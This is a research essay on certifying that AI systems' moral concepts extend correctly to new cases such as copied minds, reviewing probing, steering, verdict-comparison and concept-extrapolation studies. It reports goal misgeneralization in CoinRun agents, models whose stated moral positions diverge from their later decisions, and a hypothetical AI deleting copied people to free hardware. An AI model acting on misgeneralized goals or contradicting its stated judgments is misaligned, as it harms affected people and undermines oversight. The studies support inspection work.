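Two concepts can agree almost perfectly in one setting and often disagree in another. Suppose a case has two features, $s$ and $t$, which vary independently and follow bell curves centred on zero. People judge by the sign of $s$, with positive meaning "yes", and the model judges by the sign of $s + 0.1t$. The directions of these two concepts are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$, and their cosine is $1/\sqrt{1.01} \approx 0.995$, where 1 would mean the directions are identical.

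To find how often the verdicts differ, measure $s$ and $t$ each in units of its own standard deviation. The cases then form a round cloud, and the boundary between "yes" and "no" is a straight line through its centre for people and another for the model. The disagreements fill the two narrow wedges between these lines. Their share of all cases is the angle between the lines divided by $\pi$:

$$\text{disagreement rate} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(0.1 \times \frac{\text{sd}(t)}{\text{sd}(s)}\right).$$

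| How much $t$ varies compared with $s$ | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| a tenth as much | 0.3% |
| equally | 3.2% |
| ten times as much | 25% |

The two directions are the same in every row, and only the cases change. In the running example, $s$ might be how much someone stands to lose, and $t$ might be how much the number of bodies differs from the number of separate streams of experience. Among ordinary people $t$ hardly varies. If it varied a hundredth as much as $s$, inspectors with 3,000 test cases would expect about one mismatch and would have a 38% chance of finding none. If they found none, they could use the 3/n bound to report a mismatch rate below 0.1%, even though the model disagrees with people in a quarter of the cases where $t$ varies widely.

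Cases about copies might also all lie on the same side. If $t$ were always twenty times the standard deviation of $s$, the model would answer "yes" to nearly everything and differ from people in about 48% of cases, always by answering "yes" where they answer "no".

Looking at the fitted direction would not reveal the problem, because the weight on $t$ has almost no effect on familiar verdicts and the data cannot determine it. Ying and colleagues found a way to take this into account. For two probes with directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, they calculate a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations on the test data:

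$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Directions along which the test data barely vary then have little effect on the result. In the example, this weighted cosine is 0.99995 when $t$ varies a tenth as much as $s$, and 0.71 when it varies ten times as much. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

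To use the formula on copied minds, inspectors would need a probe fitted to our verdicts about them, and we have no such verdicts. They could still calculate $\Sigma$, which requires only running descriptions of copied minds through the model. If the activations varied widely along directions that were nearly constant in the certified cases, inspectors would know that the certificate did not cover copied minds. They still would not know how much weight we would want those directions to have.

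### A theory of when a direction carries over

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a mathematical account of how well a concept's direction in one context matches its direction in another. Their model world contains squares and circles, each red or blue. Let $u_{red}$ be the direction from the average red circle to the average red square in a network's activations, and let $u_{blue}$ be the same for blue shapes. The cosine between them, $\alpha$, measures how well the concept of shape carries over from one colour to the other. A probe trained only on red shapes then makes errors on blue ones at a rate of about

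$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\|u_{blue}\|}{2\sigma_{blue}}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\sigma_{blue}$ is the spread of blue shapes along the probe's direction and $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. If the fraction equals 2, the error rate is 2.3% when the directions match perfectly, 16% when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 50% when it is 0.

This formula places the probe's threshold midway between the average blue square and the average blue circle. Finding that point requires knowing which blue shapes are squares, or at least having equal numbers of squares and circles. For cases about copies, nobody knows what share should come out as "yes".

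For a simple network without nonlinear steps, Yang and colleagues solved the whole course of training exactly. The alignment settles at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

Here $\nu_x$ measures how much the effect of shape depends on colour in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape itself, and $\nu_y$ measures the same for the outputs the network learns to produce. If either is zero, the directions match perfectly. Values of 0.39 and 0.08 give an alignment of 0.70. By analogy, a direction for harm should carry over well from neighbours to strangers if either the texts or the training targets treat harm to both groups the same way.

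If shape has a strong enough effect in the data, the alignment rises above this level during training and then falls back to it. The peak is higher when the network starts with smaller weights. Anyone who inspected such a network near the peak would overestimate how well its concepts would carry over after further training.

Yang and colleagues also proved that two common types of nonlinear step cannot improve a positive alignment and generally weaken it. To test this in real models, they temporarily replaced the step in one layer with a linear one. In DINOv3, a large image model, the alignment of the shape direction improved or held steady at every layer. In a small version of Gemma 4, a Google language model, they tested 18 translation concepts such as "English to Spanish", each with 80 pairs of common words. The average alignment rose from 0.207 to 0.242. The accuracy of probes trained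 on half of the word pairs and tested on the other half rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, although it fell slightly for French to Spanish.

These gains are small, but a theory predicted their direction in advance. They do not extend to unprecedented cases, because the network in the theory trains on all four combinations of shape and colour, and only the probe is new to blue shapes. Copied minds would be new to both the inspectors' probe and the AI, except that the AI would have read about them in fiction and philosophy.

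### Directions that change during a conversation

The meaning of a direction may change even within one model. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to yes-or-no questions about ethics in Gemma 3, an earlier Google model. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, unethical answers scored higher on the probe's "ethical" direction than ethical ones did. A similar probe for factual questions also reversed. The researchers suspected that both probes were detecting the answer that the situation called for, which is normally the true or ethical one.

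They therefore fitted a stricter direction for factuality, including opposite-day examples in the training data. They then replayed long conversations in which a model had claimed to be conscious or taught the spiritual power of chakras. Along this direction, questions on the conversation's topic still flipped, while general science questions stayed roughly where they had been. The model's answers followed the same pattern. After the chakra conversation, it still answered 95% of general questions correctly, but its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero.

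When the researchers replayed an argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped each time the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories, which the model could treat as fiction, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think it is better to describe the model's representations as adapting to the role it is playing than to say its beliefs change. They tested few conversations and followed only factuality through the long ones. The effect was clear in the 27- and 12-billion-parameter versions and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so increasing a model's size does not seem to remove it.

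An AI that divided a region of space would have dealt for a long time with the copies, their lawyers and the other claimants. Its reading of "person" might shift on the questions under dispute. If inspectors then repeated their tests on ordinary people, those tests would correspond to the general science questions and might show no change.

### Steering and ablation

All the probe results so far concern what a model represents, not what it uses. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a concept and then intervening on it is a stronger test than either alone. Besides ablation, which removes a direction as amnesic probing does, researchers can use steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations,

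$$h' = h + c\,v,$$

and see whether the model's behaviour moves as the concept would predict.

Yu and colleagues steered their 14 models and had them fill in a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted almost in proportion to $c$. Steering towards care raised the ratings for care, and steering away lowered them. When Xu and colleagues steered with their own directions, this changed the model's preference between the options labelled A and B but did not make its ethical judgments more accurate.

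The two outcomes are compatible because a model can rate statements about care more highly without getting better at telling which acts are caring. The questionnaire result shows that the direction affects moral answers. A certificate would also require evidence that the direction makes the model sort cases as people do.

Any large enough push might disturb a model, so a steering test also needs controls. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for correct answers on 200 questions and steered models on 617 others. Pushing a Qwen model along a random direction changed its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and pushing at right angles to the fitted direction changed it by 0.3 points. Neither change was statistically significant, so the push alone would not explain an effect of the fitted direction.

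The best direction for reading a concept may not be the one the model uses. Ying and colleagues steered a small Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth generally made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while a general direction, readable across all their datasets, made it do slightly worse. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones and that only the specific ones drive the answers. Factual questions may favour directions learned from facts. But if moral concepts work the same way, inspectors could read a broad concept of human interests from the AI while its decisions depended on narrower concepts for patients, tenants or voters, and they could not tell which of these would apply to copies.

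In the example with two directions, both tests also fail to distinguish the model's concept from ours on familiar cases. Adding to $s$ moves the model's score exactly as it would move ours. Removing $s$ leaves only $0.1t$, which carries no information about the right verdict, so the model guesses, as it would if it had used our concept. Only steering along $t$ would reveal the difference, and inspectors would first have to suspect that $t$ matters.

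Researchers run these tests on familiar cases because they need to know what a correct change would look like. Yu and colleagues could use a questionnaire whose items psychologists had already sorted by concern, and the steering tests on factual questions had known answers. Researchers have no comparable questionnaire or set of answers for copied minds. They also can't assume that a result on familiar cases will carry over to new ones. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same push made the model more inclined to answer "yes" to questions about chakras in an empty conversation, but more inclined to answer "no" after the long conversation about them.

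Inspectors could still run part of the test on an unprecedented case. They could describe the woman's copies to the AI, ask whether it would delete one to free up hardware, then remove the direction for harm from its activations and ask again. If it refused the first time and agreed the second, its concept of harm probably covered copies in some way. If its answer stayed the same, the concept might not cover copies, or the AI might store the same information elsewhere. The AI might also respond differently to a written description than to a real request for the hardware.

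## Comparisons of moral verdicts by models and people

Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, but anyone who can question a model can compare its moral verdicts with people's. Researchers have done this with large sets of written cases. If a model agrees with people on ordinary cases and still agrees when researchers change them, that is some evidence that it extends moral concepts to new cases roughly as people do.

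### A few changed words

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that this depended on scenarios whose wording was common in the model's training text. They reworded 30 of the scenarios so that each looked almost the same but meant something different. In one, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones. In another, someone who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

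The 374 participants, all based in the United States, rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times each. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, reworded | Average size of the change in rating |
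|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

On average, people rated the campaign for wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.6 and the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81, respectively.

The correlations of 0.99 are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. People's average ratings of the original scenarios fall into two clusters, with 16 acts near +3, 14 near −2.7 and none in between. A rater who could say only "good" or "bad" would therefore reach a correlation of about 0.99. If the same rater ignored the rewording and repeated those 30 answers, the correlation with people's new ratings would be about 0.52, close to what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini achieved. Llama and Centaur did somewhat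 better. Nearly 190 people rated each version, so the averages are accurate to within a few tenths of a point, and chance variation among participants cannot explain the drop in correlation.

An AI with a very crude concept of harm could pass a test made up only of clear-cut cases, so inspectors would need many cases on which people's verdicts fall between the extremes.

Schröder and colleagues attribute the result to how models learn. A model trained on text should respond sensibly to text that resembles its training data, but two sentences can have nearly the same wording and very different meanings. In the running example, "she deleted an old copy to free up space" resembles many sentences about computer files. An AI that relied on this resemblance would judge the deletion acceptable, even if the copy were a person.

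The experiment is a limited guide to current systems. All four models are old or build on an old one, and it would be surprising if current frontier models still treated "rightfully" and "wrongfully" alike. Some of the new scenarios are also absurd, such as one in which a man blocks his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. The participants disagreed with one another more about the reworded scenarios than about the originals. Still, the study shows that a model can agree almost perfectly with people on one set of cases and very poorly on cases that differ by a word or two.

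Models' answers can also change with wording that should make no difference. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The model answered yes 14% of the time when the prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when it asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Most answers to the first prompt were refusals or evasions, which Himmelreich attributes to safety training rather than a moral view. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had answered yes to the first prompt 30% of the time.

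A single prompt can therefore make a model's verdicts look much closer to ours, or much further from them, than they usually are. This limitation also applies to the rewording experiment, which used one prompt format. Himmelreich tested only OpenAI models, but *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that inducing an emotion, another irrelevant influence, shifted the moral verdicts of seven models. Human annotators did not show the same systematic shifts.

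### Changed circumstances and new combinations

In the rewording experiment, the facts of each case changed while the text stayed similar. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied changes that psychologists know affect people's judgments. Their dilemmas set a moral rule against some benefit, such as whether to kill a gang's leader to save hostages. They spelled out the lives that breaking the rule would save, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced the strangers with the reader's own family.

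Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people also became more willing to break it. Their willingness rose most when the victims were close to them, by 12 points, and least when the text spelled out the consequences, by 8. Most of the models, by contrast, responded most strongly to the consequences.

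A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict whether its preferences would shift as theirs did when the dilemmas were altered. OpenHermes, an older 7-billion-parameter model, matched people's preference on only 35% of the original dilemmas, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it on 50%, yet OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's. With at most 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, and most of the reported correlations are below that. The results are too noisy to rank the models, but they give inspectors no reason to assume that a model that agrees with people on the original dilemmas will also agree with them on altered ones.

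Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, found more carry-over when new cases combined familiar acts. They asked ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two people was morally better when each had done one thing. From these choices they gave 229 acts an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses. They then invented 160 people who had each done two of these things and repeated the comparisons. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the invented people's ratings.

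The one consistent exception was that a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong beat a person with two minor virtues in all ten models, although the ratings of their acts had almost the same sum. The average lead was 35 Elo points, which on the usual scale corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. The effect on any one choice is small, but testing the acts separately would not have revealed it.

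Zhang and colleagues also gave 25 people five comparisons of this kind. The participants were divided, while all ten models favoured the same person in each comparison.

### Cases on which people disagree

The contrast between divided people and unanimous models also appears in real disputes. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong. Because models train on Reddit, the researchers had a model retell each story in neutral language and kept only the 7.2% of stories that it never recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, in which commenters said whether the behaviour was acceptable and why.

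Researchers asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, then compared the proportions of "acceptable" verdicts. If 60% of commenters and 85% of the model's answers found the behaviour acceptable, the gap would be 0.25. The average gap was about 0.23 to 0.25 for the best single models and 0.22 for a panel of several models.

Where at least nine in ten commenters agreed, the models came close to the human distribution of verdicts. Where commenters split almost evenly, the gap between models and people rose to about 0.3 for the panel and 0.34 for OpenAI's models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Part of this gap is unavoidable because a dilemma has 32 human verdicts on average, and two groups of 32 people from the same evenly split crowd would typically differ by 0.10.

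Most of the familiar cases that inspectors would use to certify an AI would be of the kind models handle best. The disputed Reddit cases are closer to the copies in that people disagree about them, but they concern weddings, money and rude relatives, which people have argued about for centuries. A gap between models and people on these cases is a reason to worry that an AI's verdict on the copies may also differ from ours, but we can't use it to estimate by how much.

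A gap in proportions between models and commenters is also not necessarily an error. If commenters split evenly but would agree on reflection, at least half of them are giving a verdict they would then reject. A model that always gave the verdict they would agree on would meet the standard of reflective endorsement better than they do. The study can't show whether the models do this, because it has only the commenters' first reactions.

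Uniform verdicts still matter when one AI makes every decision. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes similar results from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models share people's average preferences but exaggerate them, choosing the preferred option almost every time. Suppose 60% of people would count the copies in the running example as claimants. If many human judges decided such cases, about 40% of the rulings would go the other way, and people could compare the results. If one AI turned the 60% preference into a rule, there would be no opposing rulings to compare.

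Russo and colleagues reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08 by prompting the models with values that people had mentioned when discussing dilemmas on the same topic. On the most disputed dilemmas, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.05. This suggests that the models could reproduce the range of human views once they had been told it. Nobody could supply this information from experience for the copies.

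### The reasons behind a verdict

Two judges can agree on a verdict for different reasons and then disagree on a new case where only one of the reasons applies. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found such differences when five models and two groups of 125 and 742 people rated the character and motives of a physician who discovers fraudulent billing. In some versions she stays silent, and in others she reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

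Most models ranked the physician's character in the four versions much as people did. But every model rated her as more motivated to help others when she reported the fraud than when she stayed silent, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, whereas people did not. People also suspected her of more hostility towards colleagues when she reported, while the models showed little or no consistent change. In four of the five models, hostile motives were also less closely connected with judgments of her character than in people's answers.

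In the running example, many people would suspect that the woman made 999 copies to obtain half the region, and that suspicion might affect whether they honoured the copies' claims. A model inclined to see generous motives might treat her request as it would any other, even if its verdicts on ordinary property disputes matched ours.

Asking the model to explain itself might not reveal such differences. In the Reddit study, models gave reasons that people also gave, but from a narrower range. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

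Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found even less variety in the style of argument. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a broken promise, and a man who steals a drug to save his wife. Other models then sorted the answers by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules at stage 4, to abstract principles at stages 5 and 6. These models placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, where earlier research would put about 20% of people. The average stage for each dilemma ranged only from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

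Kasat and colleagues conclude that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. Some models argued from high principle but chose an action more typical of a lower stage of moral development, although the largest models trained for reasoning did this least. The models' uniform scores across dilemmas are weaker evidence for the conclusion. A stage describes the type of argument, so someone who appeals to rights in both the stolen drug and broken promise dilemmas would get the same score for each, even if they paid close attention to the differences. The models that assigned the stages had also learned to favour principled language, as the researchers acknowledge, and no people answered the same prompts.

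The study suggests that inspectors would learn little from an eloquent justification, because even the 8-billion-parameter Ministral had an average stage of 5.17.

### Evidence that models know what matters

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that many of these pessimistic conclusions come from how researchers test models. They re-examined MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. When other researchers graded frontier models' essays against the checklists, the models scored only about 60–75%. Because the philosophers had written checklists rather than essays, Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists too.

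On 100 dilemmas, the checklists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also compared the points that only one side had listed, and the models had 2.26 times as many of these as the philosophers, even on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most. Many of the philosophers' points were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After another model rewrote these points, which made up 44% of the total, the average essay score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

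This is good evidence that a model can leave a consideration out of an essay without lacking the concept. It also fits *The Grounding Gap*, which found that models rated words much as people did but produced different associations when they had to come up with their own. An AI asked to list everything relevant to the woman's claim would probably mention the copies' memories, their fear of deletion, the other 999 claimants and the incentive to make more copies.

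The models' surplus of points is less impressive because 2,559 of the 5,748 points found only in their lists concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as proposing workable steps or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Without this category, the models' advantage falls from 2.26 to about 1.6. The models and people listed almost equal numbers of points about consequences, harms and benefits, but the models listed more about duties, rights and autonomy.

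Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, although its essays scored 54%. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have enough moral knowledge. It could also mean that writing a checklist is easy, since a long enough list of sensible points will include most of what any philosopher would say. Either way, two judges of the case of the copies could agree on every item in the list and still give the woman 0.1% of the region or just over half of it, depending on how they weigh the items.

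Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas, where someone has already written down the facts. They note that a model could do well on these and still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters.

### The plucked chicken

Stuart Armstrong ran a small test of that ability on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026. According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by producing a plucked chicken. Armstrong disguised this story in a prompt where a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs one of "his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is not really human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. A third person replies that the fellow fits the definition and that excluding him would be wrong.

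Claude sided with the third person. It recognized the similarity to the story of Diogenes and advised the listener to find a plucked bird next time, but it did not consider that the small, pale fellow might be a plucked bird.

This is one answer to one prompt, and Armstrong concedes that the prompt was misleading, since "fellow" usually means a human being. He did not report trying it on people, many of whom might also have missed the chicken. He argues that an AI will sometimes receive misleading descriptions, by accident or because someone wants to deceive it, and will need to notice when a description is in doubt. Claude reasoned soundly about the facts it accepted, and would probably have scored well on a philosopher's checklist.

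The same could happen in reverse with the copies. An AI that manages the region's computers might see 999 entries in a table of running programs, each listed with its memory use and the account that started it. If the AI relied only on this description, it could reason carefully about fair use of storage without checking whether it was about to delete people. None of the experiments on written dilemmas would detect this fault, because the dilemmas already use the words "person", "victim" or "family".

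### From written dilemmas to a single large decision

A model may also not act on its written verdicts. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of models' decisions in healthcare, cites research which found that models' stated moral positions diverge from the decisions they later make. An AI might say on a questionnaire that copies deserve protection and then delete them when it needs the hardware.

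Average agreement with people is a weaker guide to how a model will judge a single large decision. Researchers report correlations and mean gaps over dozens or thousands of cases, but the division of the region is one case, and people may not be able to reverse it. In the rewording experiment, GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed little on average, and its original correlation with people's ratings was 0.99. Yet it gave −3.9 to someone who simply ran on the course during a marathon to win, while people gave 1.22. A similar error in dividing the region would affect every claimant, not just one reader, as in an advice column.

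Verdicts on well-chosen familiar cases can still rule out some rival concepts of a person. Someone who loses all her memories in an accident keeps her house, and conjoined twins who share most of a body each have a vote. An AI that counted people by memories and character should get the first case wrong, and one that counted by bodies should get the second wrong. If an AI got both right, the most natural remaining concept would count people by streams of experience, which would give the copies 999 extra shares. But people who accept both verdicts might still refuse those shares because the woman made the copies herself, so getting both cases right would not show that the AI agreed with us about hers.

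Inspectors could detect some faults without any human verdict on the copies. They could describe the same division several times, calling the copies "people", "instances" or "duplicates" while keeping every fact the same, as Himmelreich did with the trolley problem. If the AI counted 1,999 claimants under one description and 1,000 under another, at least one answer would be wrong, whichever count we would endorse.

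## Experiments that teach a system to extend a concept or to stop and ask

The models in the comparisons of moral verdicts judged each case with the concepts they got from ordinary training. Other researchers have tried to train systems to extend a concept the way the people who hold it intend, or to stop and ask when the meaning is unclear. Most of these researchers use video games and photographs, where they know the right answers for new cases and can check the system's answers.

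### Agents that learned to go right

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the wall.

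This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them for a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward, and "go right" seems to have been easier to learn. An AI learning to count people faces the same kind of choice, because counting by bodies, by streams of experience, or by memories and character earns the same reward in ordinary life.

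It can be hard to guess which substitute a system will learn. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward would have been the same whether the designer cared about shape or colour.

Different parts of one agent can also learn different substitutes for the intended goal. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. The actor learned to move in a particular direction, while the critic learned to value a particular location. Inspectors who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have certified a concept that didn't guide its moves.

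The agents went for the coin far more often when its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the experiment and found that scattering the training coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agents to cope with coins anywhere. Training on unusual but familiar cases, such as conjoined twins and people who lose all their memories, might likewise help a system extend its concept of a person. But the coins varied in position during training, and position was also what changed in the test. For copies, the relevant variable is how many separate lives can start from one set of memories, and twins and amnesiacs vary much less in that.

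### Two candidate goals and one human choice

Fixing the CoinRun agents by varying their training requires someone to reward them in the unusual levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to do without those rewards by using an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). ACE looks for several goals that all fit the old rewards but differ in the new setting, and then someone chooses among them.

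The agent first trained on standard levels, where it saw which moments brought a reward. It then played the first 50 steps of 50 new levels with coins in random places, moving mostly to the right and without reward information. From these recordings, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at one typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and pick the one for the coin. The agent practised for another 100,000 steps on new levels with the chosen candidate as its reward. In a "prudent" version, nobody chose, and the agent maximized the average of the two candidates.

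| Agent | Share of 50,000 new levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows that an agent can often pick up the coin just by running into it. Standard training improved on the first-row result by 3.63 percentage points, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to better avoidance of monsters and lava. The ACE agent with a human choice improved on the same result by 16.20 points. There were enough test levels that chance in their selection could move each figure by only about half a point. The agent's behaviour also changed as it should have. In one level, the standard agent jumped past the coin and stayed against the far wall, while the ACE agent turned back for it.

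The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, while agents on ordinary CoinRun levels get it about 95% of the time. It may not have learned the goal well, or it may have had too little extra practice compared with the 200 million steps of its original training. The standard agent had no extra practice on the new levels, so part of the ACE agent's lead could come from familiarity with them. Giving another agent the same extra practice with "go right" as its reward would have shown how much of the lead came from familiarity.

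Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, also tested ACE on pictures of faces in which every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue one. ACE separated expression from colour, even though networks learn colour much more easily.

### How ACE makes classifiers disagree

The CoinRun experiment used a proprietary version of ACE. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published a version for images and text in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. It trains several classifiers together, all of which must reproduce the labels on the old data. In the new, unlabeled data, it looks for cases where the classifiers already tend toward different labels and trains them to disagree more strongly.

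With two classifiers, let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the probabilities that they give to "yes" for a new case $x$. The probability that classifier 1 answers "no" and classifier 2 answers "yes" is

$$p_{01}(x) = \bigl(1 - p_1(x)\bigr)\,p_2(x).$$

Suppose that the question is whether someone is a separate claimant. For a copied mind, the classifiers might give 0.4 and 0.6, so $p_{01} = 0.36$. For an ordinary neighbour, both might give 0.95, so $p_{01}$ is only about 0.05. ACE takes the $k$ cases with the highest values and adds the average of

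$$-\log\bigl(1 - p_1(x)\bigr) - \log p_2(x)$$

over these cases to the quantity that training minimizes. This pushes classifier 1 towards "no" and classifier 2 towards "yes" for the copy, and leaves the neighbour alone. ACE does the same for the opposite pattern of answers. Small differences that arose by accident thus grow into two distinct concepts.

ACE would be useful to inspectors because it might find rival concepts that nobody had thought of. It needs only descriptions of copied minds, which people can write today, not judgments about them.

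But someone has to set $k$. ACE needs a lower bound on the mix rate, which Daniels and colleagues define as the share of new cases on which the concepts really disagree. If 100 of 10,000 new descriptions concerned copies and the bound were 10%, ACE would require disagreement on 1,000 cases. At least 900 of those would be about ordinary people, so the classifiers would be trained to disagree where the concepts agree. Across six datasets, a bound of 50% worked best when the true mix rate was 50% or more and poorly when the true rate was lower. Daniels and colleagues suggest choosing the bound by finding where errors on held-out data start to rise. This gave a good signal on artificial images and a weaker one on realistic images, but they chose the cut-off using knowledge of the right answers.

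Earlier methods make stronger assumptions. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced DivDis, which also learns several classifiers from data in which a misleading feature predicts the label perfectly. DivDis works best if the misleading feature and the intended one are unrelated in the new data, so that they disagree about half the time. Another method, D-BAT, works best if they always disagree.

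Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, tests whether a system can tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds in training appear against water and most landbirds against land. Ordinary training identified 84.7% of the test birds correctly, compared with 91.0% for DivDis and 92.8% for ACE with a bound of 50%. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the figures were 51.1%, 67.7% and 70.9%. ACE's other classifier also recognized the background in 90.7% of pictures, compared with 72.9% for DivDis, so ACE came closer to recovering both concepts. This was an easier test than CoinRun because a few training pictures broke the usual pattern. Even so, ACE got nearly three in ten of the hardest pictures wrong, and those pictures most resemble unprecedented cases.

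The outcome also depends on which new cases the method is given. If the unlabelled descriptions were all of copies who had lived apart from the woman for a year, ACE could separate bodies from the other two concepts of a person. It could hardly separate streams of experience from memories and character, because by then each copy would probably be an extra claimant under both. ACE would also need at least three classifiers. Three classifiers can disagree on a yes-or-no question in six ways and ten in 1,022, so adding classifiers to catch unforeseen concepts soon becomes unwieldy.

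*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) independently studied this family of methods and reached less favourable conclusions. The methods' success depended on the unlabelled data and the underlying learning algorithm, and the best choice of each depended on the other. Using the second-best learning algorithm could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Learning more candidates did not solve these problems in practice.

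Daniels and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that classifiers can disagree about irrelevant features. For example, two candidate classifiers for "person" might differ only over copies on large servers. ACE reduces this risk by placing the boundaries between "yes" and "no" where the data are sparse. This assumes that human concepts have such gaps at their edges, which the researchers support with Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. Today there is a wide gap between people and software, but paused, partial and merged copies of people might fill it if they came into use.

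### Who or what makes the choice

In CoinRun, a person chose between the two goals by looking at two pictures. That person knew the designers wanted the coin, so the choice gave the system an answer people already had. For their main comparisons, Daniels and colleagues matched each classifier to a concept using labelled test data, which again requires knowing the answer beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues write that the agent should eventually make the selection itself, but leave this to later papers.

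For the copies, a person could compare two pictures of the divided region, one for each way of counting the claimants. Choosing one would again settle the matter, but the choice would only record that person's present opinion. This is still much better than letting an AI silently adopt one of the two counts. A certificate could list the candidates the inspectors found, the one they selected and who selected it.

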